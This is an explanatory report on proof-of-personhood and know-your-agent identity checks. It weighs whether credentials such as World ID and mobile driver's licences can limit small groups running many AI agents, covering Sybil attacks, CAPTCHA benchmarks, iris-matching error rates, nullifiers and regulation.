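# Proof of Personhood and Know Your Agent: Can Identity Checks Hold Back Small Groups That Use AI?

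## Why identity checks are being tightened, and what it means for one to bind

An identity check requires someone to show who or what they are before they may open an account, pay, vote or trade. Examples include a bank clerk inspecting a passport and a website texting a code to a new user's phone. Companies and governments are now adding two newer kinds. Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real human who holds no other account in the same system. Know your agent (KYA), named after banks' know-your-customer rules, covers checks that establish which AI agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority.

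An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as buying or posting, with little supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which software built around a language model plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent's principal is the person or company that it acts for and that is accountable for it.

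Website operators are tightening their checks because they can no longer assume that a visitor is a person. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a count that put automated traffic at more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025. The count includes search engines' crawlers and other harmless programs, so it is not a good measure of abuse, but it shows that a web request is now weak evidence of a human visitor. Personal agents add a newer problem, because when many customers shop through one agent, the shop cannot tell their requests apart. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports that in November 2026 Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the iris-scanning World ID, proposed a way to tell such customers apart without making every one of them give a name.

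### The Sybil attack

Most of these checks aim to stop what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many separate participants in a system that counts or trusts participants. The standard treatment, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studies peer-to-peer networks. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single bad machine can destroy it, but this protection fails if one person is posing as all the strangers.

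Douceur asked how a system can limit false identities when no trusted authority vouches for anyone. It can test newcomers directly by setting a task that one participant could not do alone, such as solving many computing puzzles at once. But participants differ in resources, and an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can present at least ρ identities. If each attacker can present g identities, a network built to tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad actors. With φ at one third and g at ten, one attacker in thirty members is enough to reach the limit. The system must also send the puzzles to everyone at the same time, or an attacker can solve them one after another and create an unlimited number of false identities. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones is even worse, because an attacker who controls as many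 accepted identities as the rules require vouchers can admit an unlimited number more.

Douceur concluded that, outside unrealistic conditions, only a logically central authority can prevent the Sybil attack. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he gave no method for the authority to ensure that each applicant gets exactly one identity. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and costly. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

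AI agents make the attack cheaper because a hundred convincing false personas no longer need people to play them. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how an operator needs only computing power to run a single agent identity as hundreds of simultaneous copies, each presenting the same valid credential. Proof of personhood does not work for the agents themselves because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues, an agent has no body to show that it is unique, and its operator can duplicate it at almost no cost.

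Registries of AI agents already show the problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a blockchain-based system in which users leave feedback on AI agents. On one blockchain, Base, 770 feedback records claimed to carry proof of a payment, and the study flagged 713 of them (92.6%) as Sybil. It flagged records with no evidence of any interaction at the same rate. The flags are inferences about who controls what, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but a declared payment plainly did not help separate real customers from invented ones.

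### Why the older checks weaken

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as warped letters or traffic lights, that a visitor solves before registering. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, calls its premise economic because the task is meant to be easy for a person but expensive to automate, which raises the cost of registering accounts at machine speed. Attackers could always pay people to solve the puzzles, and software now solves many of them too.

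Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models that process both images and text on ten families of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. On clean pages the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90%, GPT-5.4 averaged 70%, and the weakest averaged 9.4%. Four of the eight solved every text puzzle, but Opus 4.6 managed only 55.5% when it had to click icons in a given order. Success fell on cluttered pages, and fell further when the benchmark also required a plausible trail of clicks and drags. So in June 2026 a well-made puzzle still stopped a fair share of attempts. This should give site owners little reassurance, because an attacker can try again, and Porcelli cites work in which an adaptive solver recovered within months from each new defence. Harder puzzles also burden human visitors.

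A code sent by text message shows that someone can read messages sent to a certain number, but Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) note in *Personhood credentials* that software can acquire virtual numbers and handle the codes automatically. One number may also serve several accounts. Suppose a number costs K and supports m accounts, each of which costs a further c. The designer of the check expects an attacker to pay K + c per account, but an attacker who uses each number fully pays K/m + c. Using published prices, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) find in *Identity Amortization* that estimates that treat each account separately overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

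Photographs of documents are no more reliable. Some services ask a new user for a selfie with a driving licence in hand. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI tools could fake such a picture, and that criminals could buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Many firms have since moved to live video. The Paypers' *Veriff launches Presence Verification tool* reports that Veriff, which sells identity verification, now calls a live face check necessary but no longer enough, because a genuine face may belong to someone reading from a fraudster's script. Veriff is selling a replacement, but its point is still sound, because a camera can confirm a face without showing who is directing the transaction.

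### What a credential can do

Newer checks mostly divide the work among three parties. The issuer grants a credential, the holder keeps it, and the verifier checks it. With a driving licence, the licensing office is the issuer, the driver is the holder and the clerk at the car-hire desk is the verifier. Adler and colleagues separate enrolment, when the issuer checks the applicant, from usage, when the holder presents the credential to any number of verifiers. The close check happens once, at enrolment, usually with some link to the physical world, and cryptography lets verifiers rely on the result afterwards. A personhood credential, which proves that its holder is human without revealing who they are, follows this pattern.

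Under this arrangement, an attacker no longer has to defeat a new puzzle at each site. Forging the credential is very hard, so it is easier to get hold of a real one, or to use one's own in ways the verifier did not foresee.

Verifiers use credentials for three purposes. The first is to **limit** each person to a single place. A streaming service that gives everyone one free trial needs to know only whether this person has already had theirs. The second is to **trace** an act to someone answerable for it, as police use a number plate to find the keeper of a car that drove off after a collision. The third is to **admit or refuse** someone, as a doorman does when he checks a guest's age. He keeps no count of visits and may not remember the guest's name.

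Identity checks on AI agents serve the same three purposes, but these are harder to achieve when one agent acts for several people. Cloudflare illustrates the problem of tracing with Ezra, an imaginary assistant who runs errands for four clients. A shop that dealt only with Ezra cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase. A bank that catches one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which shuts out the other three. Some firms have settled for refusing agents. Amazon removed Meta's agent Muse from its store on 20 September 2026, and JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October, according to Maynard's *Ya hay agentes silenciosos en su sitio web*, a post for Akamai, which sells security services to websites.

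A check that serves one purpose well may not serve another at all. A verifier can suspend a personhood credential to keep a rule-breaker from coming back under new names, but Adler and colleagues concede that a victim who wants to sue an agent's principal must be able to identify that principal, which the credential alone does not allow. A register of agents and their owners makes that identification possible, but it does not prevent swarms if one owner may enter as many agents as they like. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists the two problems as separate threats: a swarm of agent identities that are each valid, and an owner who denies responsibility for what an agent did.

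### Small group, bind, durable

A small group means a handful of people, without a large organisation's staff, who use AI agents for work that used to need many people. The definition applies whatever their motive, so it covers both a three-person software firm and a three-person fraud ring.

A check binds a group if it makes the group give up an aim or scale it down sharply, rather than just pay somewhat more. In an invented example, a ring expects to earn $50,000 from fake reviews and spends $1,000 on accounts. A check that triples the price of accounts adds $2,000 to the ring's costs and does not bind. A check that limits the ring to three accounts does bind if the scheme needs three thousand. A price rise can also bind if it is large enough to remove the expected profit. Whether a check binds depends on the group's aim as much as on the check's strength, so a claim that a credential "works"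 is incomplete unless the group's aim is specified.

A check is durable if it still binds as AI improves, and transitional if it does not. The text CAPTCHA was transitional because it held back simple programs only until software could read the letters. Adler and colleagues base their hopes for a durable check on two limits of AI: it cannot pass as a person offline, and it cannot break well-made cryptography. Even if both limits last, they protect only the credential's issuance and authenticity, and do not control who or what operates the account afterwards. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) raises this objection to one-time personhood checks in general, arguing that once identities exist, an attacker can use automation or hired labour to maintain many of them without comparable further effort or expense.

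### Five people and a thousand agents

Five people who each hold one valid credential could run two hundred agents apiece, a thousand in total, without forging or borrowing any credentials. Each agent would carry a delegation, a verifiable grant of limited authority from its principal, so every act could be traced to one of the five.

The five people pass a check that limits accounts per person, because each opens only one per service, and a check that traces accounts to people, because all five use their own names. A verifier that admits any agent with a real person behind it admits all of their thousand agents, up to whatever quota it sets per person. Porcelli's proposal explicitly lets a person allow a program to use their quota. It limits the number of identities but not the content they post, so a machine may write every word on a page that a person vouches for. A site could forbid delegation,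 but Adler and colleagues doubt that it could easily tell if the holder signed up in person and later handed the account to an agent.

On a single forum that allows one account each, the checks limit the five people to five accounts, so they cannot pose as a thousand participants. If they wanted to swing a poll there by weight of numbers, the check binds. The limit is higher if the forum accepts several issuers, which Adler and colleagues favour for the sake of privacy. With three issuers and one account per credential, five people can open fifteen accounts. They can also open accounts on other services, and five accounts on each of two hundred sites make a thousand. Where credentials prevent sites from comparing visitors, as privacy-preserving designs intend, no one can count the group's total.

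Other aims hardly depend on the number of accounts. A thousand agents working from five properly opened accounts can write software, search a company's network for weaknesses, or trade, so the identity check does not reduce what the group can do. Tracing might still deter the five account holders if their plan is illegal and they expect a court to reach them, but then the law deters them and the identity check supplies the evidence. Much depends on whether the people behind the agents intend to follow the rules. Reid and colleagues' framework excludes cases in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. That is reasonable in a guide for organisations, but it leaves out hostile small groups.

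### The question and four answers

People disagree about whether identity checks would put a lasting limit on what a few people with AI can do, or only make it slightly harder. They differ mainly on how many harmful aims require many separate identities, and on how hard it is to obtain other people's identities.

One answer is that the checks will hold because AI cannot enrol in person or forge the cryptography, so a cap per person limits what anyone can do with false identities.

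A more sceptical answer is that identity checks hinder a determined group only modestly, because it can rent or buy credentials, or pursue its aim with the few it holds honestly.

Others reply that raising the cost of each account is enough to deter bulk uses such as spam and mass fake reviews, because each account earns so little that a small extra charge removes the profit.

The last answer is that the checks burden honest small groups more than determined ones. Maleki and colleagues show that a more expensive phone number can burden honest users most, because they buy one for a single account while an attacker spreads the same price over several accounts.

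## Proving that a user is one unique human

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential as a digital certificate stating that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. The issuer could be wrong, and the holder may well have a credential from another issuer.

A system that grants such credentials must meet two requirements. The credential limit means an issuer gives each person at most one credential and takes steps against later theft or transfer. Unlinkable pseudonymity means the holder uses a separate pseudonym with each service, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms even if the issuer and the services pool their records. These requirements are in tension because keeping a full file on everybody would be the easiest way to catch duplicates, but an issuer could most easily protect privacy by keeping no files.

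### From enrolment to expiry

Suppose Ana applies to a government office for a credential. The office has to establish that she is a real person and that it has not already given her one. It can rely on an existing document, a measurement of her body, or the word of people already in the system. If it uses her tax number, it can mark the number as used without recording which credential she received. It can then refuse a second application but cannot track what she does with the first credential. However, if the office stamps each credential with its time of issue and Ana was the only applicant at 10.04, the stamp links the credential to her.

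Applicants can complete the physical step in enrolment before the day they enrol. In MIT's *3 Questions*, Tobin South, one of Adler's co-authors, explains that an applicant must either appear in person or already have a relationship with the government, such as a tax number. A passport works because its holder completed in-person steps to get it.

Ana's phone then creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid holders. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that it has a private key matching some entry on the list, without revealing which entry. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing someone that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. A longer list hides Ana better, because she is much harder to pick out among ten million holders than among ten.

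The issuer also has to limit how long a stolen or borrowed credential stays useful. It can check from time to time that the original holder still has the credential, but such checks are hard to do privately. Adler and colleagues suggest that some issuers may find it easier to set short expiry dates.

Recovery is more awkward. If Ana loses her phone, an office that recorded only that her tax number has been used cannot tell which public key to cancel. It could have given her backup codes or a hardware token at enrolment, or kept some encrypted information for this purpose. It could also accept imperfect recovery. If credentials last a month, for example, Ana waits at most a month for a new one. But if recovery is very easy, a person can cancel and replace a credential whenever a service bans it, and so get a fresh start.

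### One secret, a different pseudonym for each service

Proof of membership would not by itself stop Ana from opening fifty accounts on one forum, because each anonymous proof looks like it comes from a new visitor. Preventing this also requires a nullifier, a string that is always the same for one person at one service. Designers of electronic cash used a similar device to stop people from spending the same digital coin twice.

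Ana's phone stores a long random secret, s. When she joins the forum, the phone computes

nullifier = H(s, name of the forum)

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length that nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. The same input always gives the same string, so a second attempt to join produces the nullifier that the forum already has, and the forum refuses it. At a shop the name differs, so the string differs too. If the forum and the shop compare their records, they find no string in common.

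The zero-knowledge proof must show both that s belongs to a credential on the issuer's list and that the nullifier came from that same s and this service's name. If the proof didn't require the same s in both, Ana could make up a new string for each visit. To allow three accounts per person, a site can add a counter to the nullifier's input and accept only the values one, two and three.

The issuer must never learn s, because anyone who has it can compute Ana's nullifier for every service and look up her accounts. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a design for biometric enrolment, therefore gives the enrolment station only a hash of s. Nullifiers do not stop ordinary tracking. A website can still recognise Ana's browser, and if she gives the forum and the shop the same email address, they can use it to link her accounts.

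Anonymous credentials date from the 1980s. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal account of what a whole proof-of-personhood system should guarantee. It uses a standard cryptographic device called an ideal functionality, which can be pictured here as a perfectly honest clerk who admits each person once, confirms facts such as age, and never lets two services compare visitors. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the clerk. The framework defines ideal functionalities for Sybil resistance, confirmed attributes and unlinkability, and gives efficient protocols that meet them.

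It also adds verifiable relationship credentials, which people issue to one another to record real dealings. The personhood credential shows that Ana is unique, and the relationship credentials give evidence of her reputation. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration that uses both kinds of credential. Companies, universities or communities issue the personhood credentials in the demonstration, and each issuer confirms only that a person is unique within its own group.

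The security proofs assume trusted authorities that attest to uniqueness, so they still rely on Douceur's central authority. They don't cover that authority's hardest task, which is deciding correctly whether Ana is new.

### How World ID does it

World, formerly Worldcoin, tries to prove that each user is a unique human with the Orb, a camera device that photographs people's irises, which nearly everyone has. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reports that the company prefers irises to documents because more than half of the world's people lack an identity document that a computer can verify, and no global system checks for duplicates across countries.

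The Orb must first check whether a live person is in front of it. False acceptances depend largely on how well the system detects attempts to fool the sensor, according to an older World white paper reproduced in WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*. The Orb then converts each iris image into an iris code, a long string of bits.

WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another chapter of the same white paper, explains how an iris image is converted into bits. The software runs filters over the image that respond to texture repeating at a given scale and in a given direction. At each point, it discards the pattern's strength and records only the pattern's position in its cycle, to the nearest quarter. This takes two bits, which change little when the light is poor or the picture is blurred.

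To compare two codes, the system calculates the share of bits that differ. Codes from different irises differ in about half their bits, as two long runs of coin tosses would. In the white paper's demonstration, adding enough noise to overwhelm the iris texture changed fewer than 20% of the bits. The demonstration did not use the deployed system's filters, but it shows why a system can use a threshold between 20% and 50% to tell whether two codes come from the same eye.

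The Orb computes the code, but a server has to compare it with everyone else's. According to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, Tools for Humanity originally ran that comparison itself. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), a paper co-written by World staff, describes a replacement that splits the database among several parties, each of which keeps a random-looking share of every code. In a simplified example, one party might store 12 and another −5 to represent 7, and neither share alone reveals anything about the 7. The parties can calculate on their shares to learn whether a new code matches an old one without reassembling any code. Bloemen and colleagues ran the calculation on graphics processors to make it fast enough for World's use.

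If no stored code matches, World lets the applicant's phone register a credential. From then on the phone proves membership and produces nullifiers, much as Ana's did. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes how the project keeps iris codes apart from users' profiles and wallets. World originally built this separation so that each person could claim its cryptocurrency once without the issuer learning anything else about them.

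This arrangement still requires trust, but shifts it to the parties that run the protocol. Wang and colleagues point out that the published protocol assumes that a majority of the parties are honest and that all of them follow the instructions. A colluding majority could rebuild the codes, and the protocol offers no guarantee against a party that departs from the procedure to change the verdict.

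Enrolment can also fail between a correct verdict and the issue of a credential. In one failure, a person opens two enrolment sessions before either has added an entry to the database. Both searches correctly find no match, and the person leaves with two credentials. In another, the person submits a real scan for the search and a blank record for storage, so the next search finds nothing. In a third, the computer that stores new records loses one without reporting an error.

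According to World's documents, it stores the same fragments that it used in the search, which should prevent the blank-record trick. The published sources that Wang and colleagues reviewed do not establish that outsiders can verify each addition to the database, or that a verdict still holds when the addition is made. They did not audit the running system, so this is a gap in the public evidence, not a known flaw. Their proposed fix ties the search, the stored record and the credential to a single scan, and rejects any session that relies on an out-of-date version of the database. They have tested its parts but have not yet combined them into a full system.

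### The April 2026 redesign

In April 2026 World announced a new version built around accounts. A holder can now use several keys on several devices, replace a key, and recover access after losing one. The account has to persist when its keys change, because if a new key brought a new secret for computing nullifiers, a banned user could change keys and return without being recognized.

World also introduced one-time-use nullifiers. If Ana's nullifier never changes, a forum can recognise her at every visit, even if it only needs to stop her voting twice. A nullifier tied to a single vote would prevent a second ballot without helping the forum recognise her at her next visit. The announcement does not describe World's exact construction.

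The launch partners included Zoom, Docusign and Tinder, and World also announced tools for AI agents. The Zoom feature goes beyond proof of membership by comparing the signed picture from the Orb, a live selfie on the participant's phone and the video frame that others in the meeting see. This ties the call to the person who enrolled, which a nullifier cannot do.

World said that people had used World ID more than 450 million times, but one person can account for many of those uses. Adler and colleagues cite the project's July 2024 announcement of 6 million sign-ups. Both figures come from the company. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported at the launch that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. A small user base limits what the check can do about Sybil attacks, because a site can hardly require a World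 ID if most of its customers lack one.

### False matches grow with the crowd

An iris system can mistake a newcomer for someone already enrolled. Let f be the false match rate, the probability that one comparison between two different people wrongly reports a match. A newcomer faces N comparisons, one for each person enrolled. The chance of getting through a single comparison without a false match is 1 − f, so if the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − f)^N. The newcomer is therefore wrongly refused with probability

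1 − (1 − f)^N

If each comparison has a one in ten billion chance of a false match, a system with 18 million people enrolled wrongly refuses about 0.18% of newcomers. With 8 billion enrolled, it wrongly refuses about 55%.

WorldDAO's copy of the white paper gives rates for a single eye. John Daugman, who developed the standard method of iris recognition, reported 1.1 × 10^-7. A leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC achieved 10^-8 in tests by the US standards institute, and World's own early, deliberately cautious estimate was 10^-6. The white paper gives no measured rate for World's algorithm, but says it performed close to Daugman's figures at the time.

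None of the single-eye rates would work at World's intended scale, so the white paper concludes that the system must declare a duplicate only when both eyes match. If errors for the two eyes are independent, the false match rate for the pair is the square of the rate for one.

| False match rate per comparison | Where it comes from | Newcomers wrongly refused at 18 million enrolled | At 8 billion enrolled |
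|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | One eye, World's early estimate | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 1.1 × 10^-7 | One eye, Daugman | 86% | Nearly all |
| 10^-8 | One eye, NEC | 16% | Nearly all |
| 10^-10 | Illustration | 0.18% | 55% |
| 10^-12 | Both eyes, from the early estimate | 0.002% | 0.8% |

Even at the rate in the last row, enrolling everyone in the world would mean wrongly refusing millions of people, so the issuer would need some form of appeal. Cheats could try to exploit the appeals too, because the software can't distinguish a real duplicate from a false match.

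Requiring both eyes to match also makes cheating easier. A person who comes back for a second credential succeeds if either eye fails to match its earlier record. NEC's low false match rate came with a 4.5% chance of missing a true match on one eye. Again assuming independence, a repeat applicant would succeed about 8.8% of the time. With World's early estimate of 0.5% per eye, the figure is 1%. Unlike the probability of a wrongful refusal, this probability does not grow with the database, because it depends only on the comparison with the applicant's own earlier record.

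These are errors in reading eyes, and someone who cheats deliberately may evade the check more often. Wang and colleagues tested their own system on a database of faces whose subjects had changed their appearance, and 1.8% of repeat enrolments evaded the check. At that rate, someone allowed unlimited tries would need about 56 to get one extra credential. Five people could get a few spare identities, but getting a thousand would take them tens of thousands of visits. Limits on attempts therefore matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues want staff to enforce them at the enrolment station, because the system has no unique record of a newcomer yet and so can't count that person's attempts.

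### Vouching and simultaneous tests

Some systems have members vouch for newcomers instead of scanning their bodies. Software then examines the resulting network of relationships. Biometric Update's *First Person Credentials next solution in line to solve proof of personhood* describes one such scheme, which uses cryptographic evidence of personal trust relationships and collects no biometric identifiers.

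Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but weak evidence that they have only one account. Ana's colleagues and her climbing club can each honestly vouch for her for a separate credential, and if the two groups do not overlap, neither will know about the other credential. Small groups can also collude. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) models attacks by random sets of five members on Ğ1, a currency whose vouching network had 2,590 members in April 2020. Software can look for suspicious clusters, but families and villages also form clusters.

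Simultaneous tests rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. At a pseudonym party, everyone gathers at a set time and each person leaves with one token. Idena, an online version, has its users solve puzzles during the same short session. The online form depends on software being bad at the puzzles, which recent results on CAPTCHAs suggest is unlikely to last. The physical form is much harder for AI to defeat, but people have to keep attending, and organisers in different towns must hold their parties at the same time.

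Neither approach has come close to World's scale. Adler and colleagues cite several thousand members for Idena in 2022 and roughly 17,000 for Proof of Humanity, another early system. Both methods could still be useful for a town or a club, which doesn't need to cover everyone in the world.

### Two issuers, a sale and a threat

Suppose Ana enrols with both her government and World. She has broken no rule, because the credential limit applies to each issuer separately. A forum that accepts both credentials receives two valid nullifiers and cannot tell that both belong to Ana, even with the help of both issuers. The stricter definition of proof of personhood allows no second account in the same system. A personhood credential therefore meets that definition only if the service accepts a single issuer or uses issuers that check for duplicates jointly. Adler and colleagues allow this deliberately,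 partly so that no single issuer controls access to everything.

That is a reasonable tradeoff for a forum worried about a thousand false members, as long as it chooses its issuers carefully. It stops being reasonable if the forum accepts any organization that declares itself an issuer, because a small group could then set one up.

Suppose that Ana sells her credential. The issuer was right that she is a real person, and it gave her only one credential, but somebody else now uses it for an account on the forum. The limit caps the total number of credentials but doesn't determine who controls them. This is why Adler and colleagues include expiry and re-authentication in the definition itself.

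If credentials expire, a buyer has to keep going back to the sellers for renewals. Suppose a buyer holds 1,000 credentials. If each lasts a year, the buyer has to arrange about three renewals a day, and if each lasts 30 days, about 33. Every renewal needs a seller who is still willing and reachable. That is a real burden for a group of five, though an AI agent could handle the messages and payments. Letting people recover lost credentials also makes buying riskier, because a seller can report a sold credential lost and have it cancelled. A live face check helps if the service requires it at every important action, not only at sign-up.

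Coercion is harder to handle. If a violent partner forces Ana to unlock her phone, the proofs it produces are still valid, because they don't check whether she consented. A face check doesn't help if he can make her look at the camera. Unlinkability protects her from companies that compare records, but if her partner extracts her secret, he can compute her nullifier for a support forum and find out what she has written there.

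Recovery would let Ana cancel the stolen credential once she is safe, but it cannot undo the exposure of her past accounts. It also helps little if the state that coerced her runs the recovery office. The issuer has trouble telling Ana from a seller who regrets the sale or a banned user who claims to have been robbed. If it accepts every claim, banned users can evade their bans by getting new credentials, but if it demands strong evidence, some victims will stay locked out.

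### Does proof of human spread power?

Proof of personhood has always had a political motive, which Adler and colleagues trace partly to online communities that wanted fair representation in their votes. If votes are allocated by money or computing power, rich people get more of them, and if each account gets a vote, anyone who can write a script to create accounts can get more too. Allocating one vote to each person would give everyone the same weight. World has similarly broad aims, saying it intends to be the "most inclusive network of real humans" and to offer finance and connection to all of them.

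Equal votes spread power among voters, but they also give a great deal of it to whoever issues the credentials. An issuer could refuse a service it dislikes, reject a group of applicants, or create credentials for people who do not exist. Unlinkability makes false credentials hard to detect from outside, since they produce the same proofs as real ones. An insider who added 1% to a list of 18 million would have 180,000 votes, far more than any outside ring could gather by visiting Orbs.

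Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raised this problem in his 2023 essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* He was broadly sympathetic to the goal but warned that a dishonest or hacked manufacturer of Orbs could generate any number of false identities. He also worried about privacy, access for people who live far from a device, and users who sell their credentials or lose control of their phones. He thought no method was good enough alone and favoured combining biometrics with social vouching.

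Buterin's 2025 essay, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, criticizes the one-per-person rule. ("ZK" stands for zero-knowledge.) People today keep separate accounts for work, family and opinions that might get them into trouble. If every major service allowed only one account per person, they would have to use the same account for all of these on each service, even though no service would learn their legal name. A government or employer could also demand a person's underlying secret and see all their activity. Buterin would prefer many overlapping forms of identity, with the cost of holding N identities growing roughly as N squared. Ten identities would then cost a hundred times as much as one, and a thousand would cost a million times as much. Ordinary people could afford a second or third pseudonym, but a bot farm could not afford a thousand.

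This objection also applies to systems with several issuers, which protect people only if no issuer becomes dominant. If nearly everyone holds a World ID, services have little reason to accept anything else, so users have little real choice of issuer. Adler and colleagues also note that some systems tie credentials to a cryptocurrency, which gives the issuer financial interests that its users may not share.

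Privacy groups focus on the biometric data. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) argues that World's assurances about deleting iris images miss the point, because the project still stores and processes codes derived from them, which thieves could steal. *The Orb's Eye*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, adds that a person cannot replace an iris as they would a password. It also says that hostile states might covertly acquire World IDs from their holders.

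A thief who stole Ana's iris code could recognise her in another iris database, and that exposure would last for life. He could not log in as her with the code alone, because the proof is made with a secret on her phone. Splitting the codes among several parties makes theft harder, since a thief would have to break into several of them at once. The protection is weaker if one company chooses all the parties, or if a court can order them to cooperate.

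### The regulators' orders

In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting and using biometric data in the country for up to three months. People had complained that the company scanned minors, gave poor information and made it difficult to withdraw consent. A Spanish court declined to suspend the order, and the company later promised not to resume until the end of the year or until the Bavarian regulator leading the European inquiry made a decision.

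That decision came in December 2024. Biometric Update's headline was that World does not comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The Bavarian office ordered World to provide a proper procedure for erasing users' data, obtain explicit consent for certain steps, and delete some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed and said that the findings largely concerned methods it had already replaced, and that its split codes were anonymous.

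Other countries have acted under their own laws. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete data in May 2025. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying people for scans. Biometric Update reported in September 2025 that a Brazilian parliamentary commission had extended its own investigation. Some governments had lifted earlier restrictions by August 2024, according to Adler and colleagues. The orders concern how World gathered and kept data, and none forbids proof of personhood in general.

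The European dispute over anonymity affects whether the check works. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so if the split codes are anonymous, World can keep them after a user leaves and recognise that user at the next scan. If they are personal data, users can generally ask World to erase them, and can then enrol again at an Orb as new users. World could cancel the old credential when it erases the code, so that nobody holds two valid ones. But the new credential would have a new secret and new nullifiers, so a forum that had banned the old account could not recognise its owner.

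## Mobile driver's licences and digital identity wallets

A motor vehicle office has an easier job than World, because it already has each driver's name, photograph and licence number. A mobile driver's licence puts that record on a phone in a form that another computer can verify. *mDL Resources*, from AAMVA, the association of American and Canadian licensing officials, defines it as a licence that is held on a mobile device and can be updated by the issuer in real time. Login.gov's help page *About Mobile Driver's Licenses* points out that a photograph of a plastic card does not count, because it lacks the cryptographic features that let someone else check it.

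Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires every EU member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds proof of identity and documents such as diplomas and driving licences. A common rulebook, the Architecture and Reference Framework, sets the standards and data formats for these wallets, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Identity*.

### Signed fields and a key in the phone

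The international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 specifies how a mobile licence works, and European wallets can use the same format. For every field, such as surname, date of birth or "over 21", the state picks a random number r and calculates

digest = H(r, name of field, value)

where H is a hash function, as in the nullifiers above. The state puts all the digests in a list, adds the licence's validity dates and a public key from the holder's phone, and signs the list.

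To reveal her date of birth, the holder sends the date and its random number with the signed list. The verifier recalculates the digest and looks for it in the list. It learns nothing about the other fields, because it has only their digests. This method is called selective disclosure. If the digests were made without random numbers, a verifier could work out a hidden birthday by hashing every possible date, since a century contains only about 36,500 and a computer can hash them all quickly. "Over 21" is a separate field, so a bar can check it without seeing a birthday.

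Anyone who received the signed list could copy it, so the phone must also prove that it is the phone the licence was issued to. Its secure hardware stores the private key that matches the public key in the list, and uses that key to sign each exchange. According to California DMV's *Mobile Driver’s License Pilot Program* (2026), a report to the state legislature, the holder of a licence in the state's own wallet app must first unlock it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. If someone changes the biometrics on the phone, the holder has to enrol again. A seller therefore can't just add a buyer's fingerprint, though she could tell him the PIN.

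The verifier also needs the state's public key. AAMVA collects these keys in its Digital Trust Service, which had 13 members after Oklahoma joined in August 2026 (AAMVA, *Oklahoma Joins mDL DTS*, 2026). The matching private key is the most dangerous one to lose, because a thief could use it to sign licences for people who do not exist. California requires three people to take part in generating its key and keeps it in a hardware module that only authorised DMV employees can access.

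A driver can usually enrol from home. To add a California licence to Apple Wallet, she scans the plastic card, takes a selfie and makes a series of head movements, and the DMV decides whether to approve the request. Enrolment therefore still relies on pictures of a card and a face, which fraudsters can fake, although the DMV can compare them with its own records. The DMV also emails drivers who have an online account when a licence has been issued in their name, and says this exposed one identity thief.

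Romania plans stricter enrolment. Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet* reports that people with a newer identity card will enrol by scanning the card's chip with their phone and entering the card's PIN, while people with the older card will have to appear in person.

### One proof of identity online

ISO/IEC 18013-5 covers presenting a mobile licence in general, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 18013-7, covers presenting one to a website or app with no clerk watching. Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, began accepting mobile licences online in August 2026.

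Suppose Ana has a California licence in Google Wallet and needs a verified Login.gov account to apply for a benefit. Login.gov sends her phone a request that lists the fields it needs and includes a random number generated for this session. The wallet shows her the requested fields, and she approves sharing them with her fingerprint. The phone then sends those fields, the state's signed list of digests and a fresh signature from its secure hardware.

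Login.gov can now check the licence without contacting the DMV. It checks that the state's signature is genuine, that the fields match their digests, and that the licence is within its validity dates. It also checks that the phone signed this session's random number, which stops a thief from replaying a response that Ana gave elsewhere.

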